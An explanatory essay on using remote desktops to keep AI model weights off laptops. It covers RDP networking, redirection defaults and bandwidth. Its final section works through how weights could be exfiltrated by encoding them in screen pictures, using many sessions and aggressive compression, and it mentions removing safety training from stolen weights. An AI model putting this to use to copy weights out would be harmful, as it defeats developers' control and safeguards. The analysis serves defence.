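# Remote desktops as a way to keep AI model weights and computing power off users' devices, and where their security fails

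## The proposal and the terms it needs

A remote desktop is a computer desktop that runs on one machine, usually in a data centre, while a person sees and operates it from another. The user's device sends keystrokes and mouse movements over the network and displays the picture that comes back. Programs, files and processing stay on the remote machine. Companies have used remote desktops for decades, mostly to make office computers cheaper to manage and to keep documents off laptops that might be lost. A newer use, in AI security, is to keep the leading AI companies' trained models, and the powerful chips that run them, in machines that those companies or their cloud providers control.

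Yonatan Cale pitched a startup around "a laptop that is just a remote desktop" on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The post, which appears in *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*, probably dates from January 2025. The laptop would hold little besides a screen, keyboard, battery and several network cards, and a strong computer in a data centre would do the real work. Cale planned to appeal to customers on comfort, since the machine could be light and cheap, with a long battery life, and would feel as though it had several GPUs inside (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models). Short network stalls make remote desktops irritating to type on, and Cale hoped to smooth them out by using Wi-Fi and mobile connections at the same time.

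The security claims are modest and take up much less of the post. Cale claims that fewer GPUs would end up with customers, and that the laptop would be somewhat more secure because defending it would be a bit more like defending a cloud computer. Cale also asks whether AI companies might want such laptops for their own staff.

The claim about GPUs is easier to understand alongside Cale's other posts from the same period. Cale had heard that chip sellers have no good way to check that a buyer will respect export controls and hold the next buyer to them. It is also hard to build a lock into a chip that a stranger owns. A commenter writing as Jonathan_H estimated that altering a single chip's circuitry with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale, would probably cost less than $1,000. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought that nobody could do this to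 ten thousand chips if the locking circuits sat in enough places on each one. Much of that argument doesn't apply in a guarded data centre, because the owner mainly has to notice a break-in, which Cale considered much easier than preventing one. But training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of data-centre chips, which laptops don't contain, so the claim matters mainly for customers who would otherwise buy whole servers.

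Nathan Helm-Burger replied that the idea would be easier without a full remote computer. A researcher could use a remote editor on a cheap laptop, keep all files and experiments on the server, and still browse the web locally. Cale had no objection if that was enough for someone's needs, but noted that local computation gives up some of the advantages. Cale had not checked whether the components already existed. Most did, and the basic scheme is older than the personal computer.

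### Where thin clients come from

In the 1960s universities and companies began to share one expensive mainframe among many people. Under time-sharing, the machine switched between users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Their terminals could only send characters and print or display the reply. From about 1984, X terminals added windows and a mouse to this arrangement on Unix systems. Tim Negris, a marketing executive at Oracle, coined the name "thin client" for this kind of terminal in 1993, when Oracle wanted to distinguish its server-based software from Microsoft's desktop programs. The Sun Ray, which Sun Microsystems released in 1999, stored no programs or files, and a user could resume the same session at another desk by inserting a smart card.

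In 1995 Citrix repackaged Windows NT so that several people could work on one copy at once, and Wyse sold terminals to go with it. Microsoft licensed the technology from Citrix, released it in 1998 as Terminal Server, and has called it Remote Desktop Services since 2009. Windows Server 2008 added a gateway, an internet-facing server that authenticates users and connects them to their hosted machines. Today a company can rent hosted desktops from a cloud provider by subscription and own only the screens.

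Organizations adopted this arrangement mostly to save money, since one central machine is easier to update than a thousand scattered ones, and cheap terminals are easy to replace. It also improved security, because a stolen terminal held nothing valuable and an administrator could monitor and firewall the data in one place. The drawback is that everyone stops work when the server fails, and an intruder who gets into it can reach everyone's files.

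### The machines and the model

The client is the device in front of the user, and a thin client does little more than send input and display what the server draws. The server is the computer at the other end. In a modern data centre, a user rarely gets a whole server. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical machine into isolated virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Much of the isolation comes from the way the processor handles memory. When a program inside a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table to find the real location. The table has no entries for memory that belongs to other virtual machines, so the program can't reach their data unless the hypervisor or the processor has a flaw. An operator can therefore keep the program that reads a model's files outside the virtual machine in which a user works.

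Those files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. It requires the weights, enough suitable chips and knowledge of the architecture, which is how the numbers fit together. Anyone with all three can run the model without its developer. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. It leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for some time, and no one can take the copy back.

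A model with 500 billion weights, each a number stored in two bytes, fills one terabyte, the size used as an example from here on. In its study of how to secure weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) assumed that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which should make theft easier to spot. However, a terabyte is large only compared with what usually crosses an office network, and it fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Running the model requires at least thirteen Nvidia H100s, common data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

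### Why anyone would steal weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all of the cost of developing it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. The thief would also need the architecture, but many employees have to know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered.

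A thief can also use a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, where anyone who has them can alter it. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish described removing the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights while keeping its ability to follow instructions, using a little training data and less than a couple of hundred dollars of computing. The developer also can't monitor how the stolen copy is used, because it doesn't run on the developer's servers.

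By 2026, people at the companies were describing the stakes as a matter of national defence against hacking. Clinton (2026), the deputy security chief of the AI company Anthropic, announced a keynote about the prospect that models able to find security bugs will check all new software within two to five years, which would permanently favour defenders. Clinton argued that if the weights of such a model leaked, the advantage would reverse "overnight". An Anthropic executive has reasons to consider Anthropic's weights important, but the argument does not depend on who makes it, because a model that finds flaws for software owners to fix will find the same flaws for an attacker.

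In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomers" to mean people who believe that companies cannot protect AI systems against sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage calls this a reasonable view. Attackers have many ways in and need only one of them to work, and they can spend heavily. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Brundage still considers the weights in particular a good thing to protect, and RAND's reasons for choosing them support this. Weights are bulky, and most people who use a model never need to read them directly, so a company can put a narrow interface in front of them.

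Neither reason applies to the ideas behind a model. As RAND noted, an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and a valuable training trick may amount to a few lines of code. A remote desktop shows those lines to anyone who works on them. Cale wrote elsewhere that protecting only the weights "is aiming too low", and wanted companies to move their engineering onto air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

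### Copies on laptops

A remote desktop improves matters only if users' devices now hold something they shouldn't. The most direct testimony that they do comes from Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* (30 May 2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about forty people from across the industry that has since drafted a standard for the highest of the security levels described below. She said that weights were mostly in data centres but sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected companies to reduce this until only the data centres held them.

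In this brief remark, Thiergart named no company and gave no count, and the practice may well have shrunk in the eighteen months since. But it matches a weakness that RAND lists among the ways to bypass a security system altogether, which is keeping extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places. Someone who steals a laptop holding the model doesn't need to break into an expensively protected data centre. Moving the researcher's whole desktop to the server removes the reason to have such a copy, but it does not delete copies that already exist. A company could also forbid these copies without changing anyone's laptop.

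### Five levels of attacker

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill. For each category, it defined the security level a company needs to withstand those attackers and all weaker ones.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
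| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, AI companies and the wider security industry, and compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then placed defences against each attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, meaning they could plausibly carry it out. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for everyone below the state agencies of SL4. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about the strongest, whose best operations seldom become public, so the top of the scale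 is less certain than the bottom. They did agree that insiders are a serious risk.

In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started parts of SL4, and some were well below these levels. She called SL5 "really, really hard" and wanted the infrastructure for it within one to two years. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows five years of research and development for the same goal.

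The levels describe the defences of a whole organisation, so a remote desktop has no level of its own. It can prevent one kind of attack, such as the theft of a laptop with weights on it, without making it any harder for a bribed administrator to steal them. More generally, RAND says that strong defences against one category of attack don't protect against the others.

### Three uses of the same arrangement

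What moving the computation protects, and from whom, depends on who is at the keyboard. Cale already has two different people in mind in a short post.

A customer may rent computing power from a provider that keeps the chips, so the customer cannot resell them, open them up or ship them abroad. The customer can still use the chips for whatever the contract and the provider's monitoring allow. The machine may hold no frontier weights, or the weights may belong to the customer, who then has to worry about what the provider could do with them.

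The other is an employee of an AI company whose work brings them close to the weights. The company wants to keep the weights off laptops that could be lost or hacked, and to some extent away from the employee. This is the hardest case, because researchers need broad access to do their jobs and many of them work away from the office. *So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026), a conference talk by an Anthropic security engineer, discusses how to protect multi-terabyte weights when remote research makes a true air gap impractical. Cale's own wishes conflict here, because a remote desktop reached from home needs an outside connection and an air-gapped network has none. Cale expected that a company that put off the problem until security became critical would end working from home, and suggested experimenting earlier with secure offices closer to where employees live.

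The public mostly queries models through a website or an app. Inference already happens on the developer's servers, and only the prompt and the answer travel between the user and those servers. A remote desktop would add almost nothing to the secrecy of the weights, and it would give each user access to a far more complicated system than a text box. Users can still copy the model's answers, up to the limits on their accounts.

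## What crosses the network in a remote desktop session

At its core, a remote desktop session sends the user's keystrokes to the remote computer and sends pictures of the screen back. Much of the security argument depends on the user receiving only pictures, because they then can't simply copy a file. But most products can also carry files, printouts and sound over the same connection, and some of these functions are on unless an administrator turns them off.

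Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) is a convenient example because Microsoft documents it in detail and sells two cloud services that use it. Azure Virtual Desktop lets a company run its own pool of hosted machines, while Windows 365 gives each user a hosted PC. Other products differ in the details.

### Logging in and reaching a machine

Traditionally, the hosted machine listened for incoming connections on a fixed network port, so a company had to leave an opening in its firewall. In Microsoft's cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Network Flows*, a small program on each hosted machine instead connects outwards to Microsoft's servers when the machine starts, and keeps that connection open. The hosted machine therefore never has to accept a connection from the internet.

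The user logs in through an app on the client. Microsoft's identity service checks who they are and returns a session token, a secret that proves they have logged in. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user. The client sends the token to another service, which returns a list of the machines the user may connect to, with digitally signed connection settings for each.

When the user picks a machine, the client connects to a gateway that has a short delay and few existing connections. The gateway checks the request and passes it to a broker, the service that finds the right hosted machine. That machine already has a connection to the broker, opened at startup, which the broker uses to tell it to connect to the same gateway. Once both the client and the machine are connected, the gateway can relay data between them.

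Encryption protects both connections. Inside them, the client and the hosted machine set up another connection, encrypted end to end. The hosted machine's operating system generates its own certificate for this inner connection, and Microsoft does not support certificates from an outside authority in Azure Virtual Desktop. The user therefore relies on Microsoft's service to connect them to the right machine.

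So far the session runs over TCP, the internet's usual method of reliable delivery. The two ends then try to switch to UDP, a simpler method that doesn't wait for lost packets. If they can reach each other directly, all session traffic, including the pictures and input, moves to the direct connection and bypasses the gateway. If they can't, the traffic goes through a Microsoft relay.

A company that wants to limit or record what a session sends out can't count on doing so at the gateway. It has to do so on the hosted machine or at the edge of the data centre's network. Microsoft also advises customers not to decrypt and inspect session traffic in transit, because that slows the session down.

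### From a keystroke to a changed screen

When a researcher types a letter into an editor, the client sends the hosted machine a record of the key press. Most such actions take less than 100 bytes, according to Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements*. The hosted machine passes the key press to the editor as if it came from an attached keyboard. The editor then adds the letter to the document and redraws its window. The document stays on the hosted machine, and even the drawing happens in that machine's memory, because its "screen" is only an array of pixels.

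Microsoft's *Graphics encoding over the Remote Desktop Protocol* describes how the hosted machine then decides what to send. The software first checks whether the new picture contains video, and if so hands it to a video codec, a program that compresses moving pictures. Otherwise it looks for changed areas, movement such as scrolling, and content already in the client's cache. It sorts what is left into text and images and compresses each with a suitable codec. Text makes up about 80% of the graphics data in an average session, so Microsoft built a codec specifically for it.

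The client decompresses the result, often with the video hardware that most devices have, and updates the display. If nothing on the screen changes, the hosted machine sends little more than a signal of about 20 bytes every five seconds to show that the connection is alive.

The delay before the researcher sees a typed letter is the time the key press takes to cross the network and the picture takes to come back, plus the processing time at both ends. On an ordinary laptop, displaying the letter doesn't depend on the network.

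### Drawing commands, pixels and video

Engineers have tried three main ways of sending a screen. In the X Window System, the basis of the X terminals of the 1980s, a program on the server sends drawing commands, such as instructions to open a window or draw a line, and the client carries them out. X could also send text as characters for the client to draw, so the client received the words themselves, not just a picture of them. Early versions of RDP also used drawing commands, but simpler ones, and ran the whole user interface on the server.

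An instruction to draw a rectangle is much shorter than a list of its pixels, but X's drawing commands did not save much bandwidth in practice, according to *THINC* (Baratto, Kim and Nieh, 2005), which presented another remote desktop system. X also needed frequent exchanges between program and client over the network.

The second way is to send changed pixels. VNC, a widely used open system, reads the picture after the server has drawn it and compresses it, so the client can be very simple. But information about how the picture was drawn is lost, so a plain blue rectangle reaches the compressor as thousands of blue pixels. Sun's SLIM protocol for the Sun Ray was a compromise that used a few simple drawing operations. THINC has a similar set of five: send raw pixels, copy an area of the screen elsewhere, fill an area with one colour, tile it with a pattern, or fill it using a two-colour image.

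Baratto and colleagues compared THINC with seven systems then in use. They loaded 54 web pages in a row, using a mechanical device to press the mouse button at exact moments. They did this first on a local network and then with an artificial round-trip delay of 66 milliseconds, about that of a connection across the United States. X slowed down the most, taking roughly two and a half times as long per page. GoToMyPC, a commercial service, sent the least data over the long-distance connection but needed almost three seconds per page, partly because it compressed heavily and routed everything through an intermediate server.

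Waiting also degraded video. VNC's picture quality halved on the slower connection because its server sent each update only after the client requested it. THINC sent updates without waiting for requests and played the film perfectly, at about 24 megabits a second. A PC that fetched the original compressed film needed only 1.2 megabits a second. THINC needed twenty times as much because the server had already decompressed the film to display it.

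Baratto and colleagues were testing their own design, and every product in the comparison has changed since 2005. I still expect long-distance connections to slow down protocols that require many round trips, because better compression doesn't shorten a round trip.

The third way avoids much of THINC's waste by compressing the screen as video. Codecs such as H.264 save space by describing how each frame differs from its neighbours. They suit moving pictures better than small text, and Microsoft found that typical versions of H.264 left a halo around text. Video codecs usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which matters little in a film but blurs the edges of coloured letters. RDP 10 therefore added a mode that keeps colour at full resolution.

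Current products mix these methods. By default, RDP uses its own codec for text and H.264 for video, but it can switch to H.264 for the whole screen. H.265, a newer codec, uses 25% to 50% less data than H.264 for the same quality. Citrix also offers a whole-screen video mode, *Thinwire Full Screen Encoder*, which can send up to 120 frames a second but uses more bandwidth.

### How much data a screen needs

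An ordinary high-definition screen is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. With 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames a second, the uncompressed picture comes to

1920 × 1080 × 24 × 30 = 1,492,992,000 bits a second,

or about 1.5 gigabits. (Microsoft's own page gives "237 Mbps" for such a screen, but this looks like a slip of units. At 32 bits per pixel the screen produces about 237 mega*bytes* a second, or 2 gigabits.)

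Cale put the need at 10 to 20 megabits a second for someone playing a game, an estimate that came from Anthropic's model Claude. That is 75 to 150 times less than the raw picture. Microsoft publishes figures for one high-definition screen, both for the default mix of codecs and for full-colour H.264:

| Activity | Default | Full-colour H.264 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.3 kilobits/s | 0.3 kilobits/s |
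| Editing in Word | 100–150 kilobits/s | 200–300 kilobits/s |
| Working in Excel | 150–200 kilobits/s | 400–500 kilobits/s |
| Editing slides in PowerPoint | 4–4.5 megabits/s | 1.6–1.8 megabits/s |
| Browsing a site full of images | 6–6.5 megabits/s | 0.9–1 megabits/s |
| Video on half the screen | 8.5–9.5 megabits/s | 2.5–2.8 megabits/s |

All of these figures are below Cale's range. Microsoft separately recommends 5 megabits a second for a high-definition screen at 30 frames a second and 15 for a 4K screen, which has four times as many pixels. Cale's estimate therefore seems about right as an upper bound for one person using one screen. Someone who mostly edits text would use around a hundredth of that bandwidth.

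Cale also pointed out that large downloads don't add to this. A file the user downloads goes to the hosted machine over the data centre's fast connection, and the laptop receives only a picture of the progress bar.

However, these figures describe normal use rather than limits. RDP keeps measuring the available bandwidth and can use all of it when the screen is busy, so the traffic during theft through the screen could exceed these figures. The argument about downloads also assumes that the user has no other way to copy the file to the laptop.

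### Clipboards, drives and other side features

RDP divides its connection into separate channels, one each for graphics, input, and functions such as printing and device sharing. Other companies can add their own channels. The side features exist because a remote desktop is hard to work on if you can't print to the printer next to you or paste an address from your own email.

The shared clipboard is probably the most familiar channel. According to Microsoft, in Azure Virtual Desktop it carries text, images and entire files in either direction. Drive sharing makes the client's disk appear as a folder inside the remote desktop, so saving a file there sends it to the client. A shared printer receives the document itself, and Microsoft gives the example of a 200-page printout that uses far more bandwidth than the typing that preceded it. USB sharing connects a device plugged into the client,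 such as a memory stick, to the hosted machine.

The client also receives any sound the hosted machine plays, and a program can turn data into sound, though much more slowly than it could copy a file. Some products send video in its original compressed form and let the client decode it. This makes films play better, but the client then receives the film's data, not just images of it playing.

Even the Sun Ray, which had no disk, later gained support for USB storage. Oracle, which had bought Sun, said that sites with security requirements could easily remove this support centrally.

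Vendors disagree about which of these should be enabled by default. The table compares the defaults for new groups of machines in Microsoft's *Supported RDP properties* with those in Citrix's *Default policy settings*.

| Side feature | Azure Virtual Desktop | Citrix |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | Off | On |
| Client's drives | Off | On |
| Client's printers | Off | On |
| General USB devices | Off | Off |
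| Sound from the hosted machine | On | On |
| Microphone | Off | On |
| Serial ports | On | Off |

The defaults in Microsoft's column changed recently. In April 2025, *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* (Su, 2025) announced that new pools of machines would start with clipboard, drive, USB and printer sharing turned off, to reduce the risk of data leaving and malware coming in. The change took effect that July, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Virtual Desktop?*. Microsoft also planned the same change for new and rebuilt Windows 365 machines.

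Microsoft did not change existing pools. If a company set up its desktops in 2024 and never changed the settings, its clipboard may well still copy files both ways, and its administrators would have to check the settings to find out.

A new Azure Virtual Desktop pool still shares digital cameras and similar devices that use the Media Transfer Protocol, which transfers files to and from them. It also shares serial ports, an old kind of connection for exchanging data with equipment. Finally, it shares smart cards and passes login requests from the remote session to a security key on the user's desk. These last two mainly help people log in, and a company may have good reasons to keep them. I find it harder to see why a machine near model weights would need serial ports or a camera.

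Administrators can turn all of this off. In Azure, they can change the settings for the whole pool of machines through the web portal or a script, and they can also set rules on the machines themselves with Microsoft's Group Policy and Intune. Administrators can restrict the clipboard to certain types of data or to one direction, so that a researcher can paste a command into the remote desktop but can't copy anything out. Citrix has similar policies, and by default it allows only channels on an approved list.

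Microsoft's instructions conflict on which clipboard setting applies when the pool and the hosted machine are set differently. *Configure clipboard redirection over the Remote Desktop Protocol* states that the stricter one applies, so a rule on the hosted machine that blocks the clipboard would hold even if the pool allows it. Su wrote that the pool's settings in the portal override the rules on the machine. The safe course is to turn clipboard redirection off in both places and then try to paste something.

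Microsoft's *Context-based Redirections (Preview)* describes a newer option, still in preview, that allows or blocks redirection of the clipboard, drives, printers and USB devices depending on the conditions under which someone logs in. For example, a company could allow printing from an office computer but block it from a personal one. This is convenient, but the protection then depends on assessing the client correctly.

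How much this matters depends on who is using the desktop. A customer who rents GPUs should be able to copy their own results to their device, and doing so doesn't move the chips. But an AI company's employee with access to the weights could use a working clipboard or shared drive to copy a weight file to their laptop, even if the laptop usually receives only images of the desktop. The company would need some other control to prevent this.

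### Lag, and several networks at once

The network stalls that Cale wanted to smooth out last a few seconds. Such a stall delays one page in a web browser, but it freezes the whole screen of a remote desktop, so even the letter you have just typed doesn't appear until the stall ends. Cale gave no figures for how often this happens or how many customers leave because of it. Companies buy remote desktops in large numbers, so lag can't make them unusable. But a researcher who can choose between a fast local laptop and a remote desktop that freezes a few times a day will probably choose the laptop.

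Distance explains some of the delay. When Baratto and colleagues ran their server in New York, an average web page took 0.43 seconds to appear on a client in the same city and 0.98 seconds on one in Helsinki, where the network round trip was 115 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for web pages but more noticeable in typing. People who use assistive tools such as screen readers need much shorter delays, and Microsoft specifies a round trip of 20 milliseconds for these tools. A company can reduce the distance by choosing a nearby data centre, but the sudden stalls that Cale described need a different remedy.

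TCP can add delay because it delivers data strictly in order. If one packet goes missing, the receiver holds back everything behind it until a replacement arrives. A remote desktop can often skip a lost picture, since a newer one will soon replace it. This is one reason to prefer UDP, which, according to Microsoft's *RDP Shortpath for Azure Virtual Desktop*, gives more consistent delays.

Cale wanted to combine the laptop's Wi-Fi and mobile connections with multipath TCP, an extension that lets one TCP connection use several links at once. If the Wi-Fi stalls, the data can travel over the mobile network, and the session continues without a new login.

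Whether this removes the stalls depends on how the software uses the links, which Cale did not specify. If it divides the data between them, it adds capacity, but one screen needs only a few megabits a second, so capacity is rarely the problem. Dividing the data could also make the stalls worse, because multipath TCP still delivers data in order, and data that arrived quickly over one link may have to wait for a packet stuck on the other.

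The software could instead send a copy of everything over both links and use whichever arrives first. Suppose each link stalls independently for one second in every hundred. Both then stall together for only one second in ten thousand. Sending two copies doubles the data, to about 10 megabits a second for a high-definition screen at Microsoft's recommended rate, which most connections can handle. Real links won't be fully independent, since a train tunnel or a crowded conference hall can disrupt Wi-Fi and mobile signals together. A second link also doesn't help when the hosted machine itself is overloaded.

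Microsoft has since shipped something close to Cale's idea. *Use RDP Multipath to improve connection reliability to Azure Virtual Desktop* describes a system that keeps up to five paths open for each session, three over UDP and two over TCP. It uses one path at a time and switches automatically to another when the active one gets worse. It prefers UDP and requires a Windows client. Microsoft finished rolling out the original version in 2025 and was still introducing the spare TCP paths when it wrote the current instructions.

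Unlike Cale's laptop, Microsoft's system switches between paths instead of combining their capacity, which is sensible for a screen. More importantly, its paths may be different internet routes that all start from the same Wi-Fi connection, in which case a bad Wi-Fi signal interrupts all of them. Cale's extra network cards would help with that problem.

Microsoft claims fewer interruptions but gives no figures, and Cale's proposal has no measurements either. Spare links would plausibly help with short network failures, and a company could test this cheaply by giving a few researchers a second connection and counting the freezes. I would start with Microsoft's approach, which uses UDP and switches quickly between separate Wi-Fi and mobile links, before building a product around multipath TCP.

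## How fast model weights could leave through a screen

Even if a remote desktop sends only pictures, a program on the hosted machine can control what they contain. A thief could therefore encode a model's weights in the pictures and, given enough time, copy the whole model.

In the worst case, an attacker already controls both a hosted machine that can read the weights and the client that receives its screen. The administrators have turned off the clipboard, shared drives and every other side feature, and the machine has no other route to the internet. An attacker who had another route would use it instead of the screen. This scenario mainly concerns AI companies' own staff.

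Calculating how long model weights would take to leave is useful because, as Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), they are so large that a limit on outgoing data might keep them in even after an attacker has completely taken over the servers. Such a limit does not protect secrets small enough to read off the screen.

### One terabyte through one screen

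Cale's upper estimate for a busy screen was 20 megabits a second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at that rate the file takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 400,000 seconds,

or about 4.6 days. The table gives the time at other rates, and for a thief who first makes the file 16 times smaller.

| Outgoing data | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One session at 20 megabits/s | 4.6 days | 7 hours |
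| One session at 10 megabits/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| One session at 125 kilobits/s, typical of editing in Word | 2 years | 46 days |
| 100 sessions at 20 megabits/s each | 67 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 5 kilobits/s | about 50 years | 3 years |

Real models are at least this big. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives their format as 4 bits each. That makes about 1.4 terabytes, which would take six and a half days to send at 20 megabits a second. Anthropic called its weights "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report, which also lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the company's defences.

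These figures are upper bounds on speed because they assume every bit sent belongs to the model. Video codecs discard detail that viewers don't notice, but a stolen file must arrive intact. A thief who wants the screen to look normal can also use only part of the picture. If a tenth of the data were usable, the transfer would take 46 days instead of 4.6.

However, the bounds hold only for the stated rates, and Microsoft built RDP without a fixed bandwidth limit. If a session could fill a one-gigabit office connection, the terabyte could be copied out in a little over two hours. The 4.6-day figure therefore depends on a reliable way to limit the session to 20 megabits per second.

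The 5-kilobit figure in the table comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which addresses a different problem, namely how inspectors could check that a data centre under an international AI agreement isn't secretly sending data out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US non-profit that works on AI risk.) The paper proposes tolerating hidden leaks of a few kilobits a second, since blocking all of them would cost much more. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take over three years to leak. That rate is too slow for working on a remote desktop, since even editing in Word needs 20 to 30 times as much.

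### More accounts, and the chance of getting caught

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled the theft of weights through a public AI service. Their attacker has taken over a server that holds the weights, and smuggles them out inside the ordinary responses that the service sends to a large number of accounts. The same formula works for desktops:

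T = M ÷ (k × E × N × s)

Here T is the time in days, M is the size of the model in bits, and k is the factor by which the attacker compresses the file. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the data that can carry stolen weights.

Brown and colleagues write the formula with compression in the numerator, as M × c ÷ (E × N × s). Their c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, for example 1/32, so k is 1/c and the two versions agree. Using 32 for c would wrongly imply that compression slows the theft.

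A single desktop running day and night at 20 megabits a second receives 1.728 trillion bits a day. With no compression and the whole picture usable, the formula gives 8 ÷ 1.728, or 4.6 days, as before.

The attacker also has to avoid detection until the last piece is out. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft on each day, the attacker succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues set p, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1%, assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. This is very generous to the attacker, who would have a better than even chance of going undetected for almost two years. If the daily chance of detection were 10%, the attacker would complete the 4.6-day theft 61% of the time and the 9.3-day theft 38% of the time. A 7-hour theft would still succeed 97% of the time.

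The model's weak point is that it keeps p fixed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they left out how a busier attacker becomes easier to detect, so in their model going faster always helps the attacker. A real attacker who uses a hundred desktops instead of one finishes a hundred times sooner, but also gives defenders a hundred odd-looking screens to notice. The formula also assumes that detection ends the theft, when in practice someone has to read the alarm and cut the connection.

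*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) pays more attention to that response time. A very fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, as when 10,000 servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. If the theft takes days or weeks, an incident team has a chance to stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth much when the last piece arrives. Theft through a single desktop at 20 megabits a second would take several days. Through a hundred desktops it would take about an hour, which is probably too short for the team to respond unless the system cuts connections automatically.

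### How far the weights shrink

Sixteen-fold compression would cut the transfer time from 4.6 days to 7 hours, so it matters a lot whether a thief could achieve it. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by storing each weight in fewer bits, but their compressed models have to run fast. A thief may be able to compress the weights more, because the stolen file can be unusable until the thief rebuilds weights of the original size from it and repairs the damage with further training.

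Brown and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. For each model, they replaced small groups of weights with close matches from a shared table, rebuilt the model from the table, and trained it again. They tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU accuracy |
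|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% |

The 16-fold claim is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is actually about 14-fold compression. The model lost only 1.6 percentage points after recovery training on 1 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 7 trillion in its original training. The recovery training alone doesn't explain this result, because a model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6%, no better than guessing.

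The exam score makes the result look slightly better than it is. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts ordinary web text, and its average error (the log loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This means the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before, on a geometric average, though it would probably still be good enough for a thief.

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. It lost 5 points at 3 bits per weight and 22 points at 1.52 bits, where the file was still only about ten times smaller. But it got only 50 million tokens of recovery training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is harder to compress or just needed more training. This uncertainty matters because frontier models are hundreds of times larger than either.

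Estimates of how far model weights can be compressed have also grown. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, put the figure at "up to" 16-fold. The 2026 paper gives a range of 16-fold to 100-fold. The higher figure depends on a test in which Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold. The rebuilt weights were close to the originals on average, but Brown and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations of the model. Weights that are slightly wrong everywhere can still produce bad answers, so 100-fold is a conjecture for now. If it is right, one 20-megabit-per-second session could carry the terabyte in 67 minutes.

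*All for 1-Bit*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), offers some independent support for the idea that larger models compress better. The researchers reduced most of the weights in models from three families to 1 bit each, with very little retraining. In each family, the larger models lost less accuracy. For example, Qwen3-8B's average score on seven tests fell by 14 points, while Qwen3-32B's fell by 8.

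Even so, Llama-3-70B dropped from 79.1% to 61.8% on those tests. Scores fell further on harder tests, where the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-14B went from 69.1% to 38.6% on MMLU-Pro, a tougher successor to MMLU, and from 89.6% to 49.8% on a programming test. A thief could recover some of this loss with the recovery training that Zhao and colleagues avoided, but these experiments didn't measure how much. The Qwen3-14B file also shrank only about tenfold, from 29.5 to 2.9 gigabytes, because the method doesn't reduce every part of a model to 1 bit.

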